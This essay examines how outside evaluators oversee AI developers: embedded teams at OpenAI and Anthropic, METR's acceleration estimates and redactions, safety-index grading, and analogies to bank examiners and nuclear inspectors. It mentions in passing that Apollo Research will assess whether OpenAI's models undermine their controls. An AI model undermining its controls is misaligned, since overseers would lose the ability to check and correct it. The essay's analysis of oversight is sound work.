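The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses that Apollo may explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it couldn't do. This right matters because readers of a report that found no problems otherwise couldn't tell whether the assessors had seen everything or very little.

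NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

According to Anthropic, a signatory, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If a set of short projects with limited access is enough to keep the pledge, other governments can't infer much about a company's oversight from its compliance.

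### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Two METR publications of 5 November 2026 are the best available test of what such access can achieve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

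METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with earlier |
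|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is about a report Anthropic wrote in August. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

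The disagreement was partly about how to describe the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic called it significant but still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The errors are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions.

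METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion about risk but said the report didn't adequately support it. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

The November assessment has a serious limitation of its own. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing parts include an analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It adds that much of the removed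 evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

### What a rival state could conclude

A government that can't see the evidence has to decide how far to trust the evaluator. Suppose Chinese officials think an American developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. An honest evaluator would write a favourable report on a careful developer 90% of the time and on a careless one 20% of the time. An evaluator under the company's influence would always write a favourable report.

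| Chance that the evaluator is honest | Chance that the developer is careful after a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% |
| 20% | 54% | 11% |

Officials who distrust an evaluator have little reason to believe a favourable report, but they have as much reason as anyone to believe an unfavourable one, because only an honest evaluator would write it. A sceptical government should therefore take METR's criticisms of Anthropic more seriously than its reassurance that the risk was low.

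This reasoning assumes that a dishonest evaluator would err only by being too lenient. Chinese officials might instead suspect that a report of doubled progress was meant to impress investors or discourage competitors. If they believed the report, they might speed up their own programme, as the United States did after Sputnik. The acceleration assessment is better evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving than of how careful it is.

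Such a report also could not settle every question of compliance. If an agreement had limited developers to 1.5 times their earlier pace, METR's estimate of about 2 would have suggested a breach, but METR also considered 1.3 possible, which would have been within the limit. The reviews are also slow. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came nearly four months later. At the pace METR estimates, the length of task that leading models can handle roughly doubled in that time. An embedded team could warn other parties sooner if its terms allowed it to report urgent findings immediately.

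### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the biggest national banks. The examiners have the legal power to demand records, and the agency can order a bank to change its practices. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose a more lenient examiner or dismiss one.

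METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also doubts its independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

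In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic is also evidence of independence. But it does need Anthropic's permission to do this work, and a company could decline to renew the access of an evaluator it found too critical.

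Larger organisations could provide more staff but may have commercial ties. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. A law could address these problems by setting a minimum level of access, charging every large developer a fee and letting a regulator assign the evaluators.

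Even examiners with legal powers can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. An AI agreement would need to specify what happens after an evaluator finds a problem, and how soon.

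### What employees feel free to say

Evaluators need access to employees as well as documents, because they may not know which documents to request. They also rely on employees to explain what the data mean and to mention problems that no report covers.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this can be. In October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute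 over AI risks*, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI's November protocols include rules on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. Clear rules should help, especially if they let staff speak to evaluators without a manager present and protect staff who do so in good faith.

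Companies also have a legitimate reason for caution. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but any organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. This is a reason for evaluators to read the most sensitive material on the company's own computers, as in OpenAI's pilot, which uses a secure area on OpenAI's premises.

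### Grading from public documents

Other assessors grade what companies publish, so that they do not depend on access. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American campaign group that wants tighter control of advanced AI. For its December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

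| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company did better than D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at or beyond human level.

This method rewards disclosure. If two companies each run ten dangerous-capability tests, but one publishes all ten results and the other only three, the graders see more testing at the first company although the effort was the same. Information sharing is also one of the six graded areas. If the areas count equally, a company that raises its grade there from D (1 point) to B (3 points) gains a third of a point overall without doing any more safety work.

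The questionnaire helps, but the graders mostly have to believe the answers. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that US and British government institutes and several independent groups had tested its o3 model before release. Anyone could confirm this with the testers. An answer about the company's internal procedures would be much harder to check.

Rewarding disclosure is still useful, because other researchers can check published results, and staff and the public can hold a company to a detailed safety plan once it is published. But the incentive can backfire when a company finds a serious problem, since publishing the finding may harm the company more than staying silent would. Graders could reduce this effect by giving credit for reporting bad results and low marks for silence.

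### Comparing companies and countries

The index's one clear advantage over embedded evaluation is that the same experts grade every company on the same indicators. Embedded evaluators see far more, but their judgements of different companies can't be directly compared. METR judged that catastrophic risk at Anthropic was low, while Apollo Research will report on whether OpenAI's models undermine their controls. These are different questions, so comparing the answers wouldn't show which company was free-riding.

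Bank supervisors have partly solved the problem of comparing judgements across firms. American examiners use a common manual to rate every bank from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as capital and management. The ratings rely heavily on judgement, but a 2 means roughly the same at one bank as at another. AI evaluators could similarly decide whether each developer had kept a particular commitment, broken it, or not supplied enough evidence. METR is in a good position to try this because it works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But each company will worry about what METR learns from the other, which may lead to more redactions.

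A greater difficulty is that these arrangements exist only at American companies. No Chinese developer is known to have a comparable internal team. METR has tested DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement, which it could do because they publish the models' parameters. Such tests show what the models can do, but not how the companies train or supervise any more advanced models they keep private.

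China could set up its own evaluators, but the United States would have as much reason to doubt their reports as China has to doubt METR's. Mixed teams would be more credible to both governments, but they would revive the fear of espionage that has prevented many arms control inspections. The two countries could start with less sensitive work, such as agreeing on a form for incident reports and having both countries' evaluators assess the same published model. If the evaluators reached similar conclusions, each government would have some reason to trust the other's evaluators when they worked alone.

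### How nuclear inspectors combine evidence

Nuclear inspectors also have to judge whether a country is hiding a weapons programme, which they can't determine by counting alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first measures a country's nuclear material and compares the result with the country's records, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It then adds evidence from seals, cameras, dust samples, satellite images, trade records and other governments' intelligence, and considers whether all the evidence is consistent.

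In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste. The IAEA asked to inspect these sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The case rested on contradictions between the declaration, the chemical analysis and the images, as nobody had found or weighed any missing plutonium.

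Combining evidence works best when a cheater can't falsify all of it at once. If each of three independent sources would miss a breach half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. METR's interviews, test scores and compute figures at Anthropic are less independent, because the company provided all of them. Evaluators could compare them with evidence from other sources, such as chip sales, satellite estimates of data centres and tests of released models.

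METR's assessment contains one comparison of this kind. Its estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that Anthropic accelerated less than its own figures indicate. It also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which would mean that the comparison understates Anthropic's progress.

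The IAEA also offers a way to handle secrets. It keeps most of what inspectors learn confidential, but it answers to a board of governments from rival blocs. Its inspectors are international staff, and a country can reject individual inspectors. An AI agency could work similarly, with a few cleared experts from each side reading the evidence that a company removed from the public report. They would need to see enough to check the evaluators' reasoning, but not the training methods or model parameters that would help a competitor catch up.
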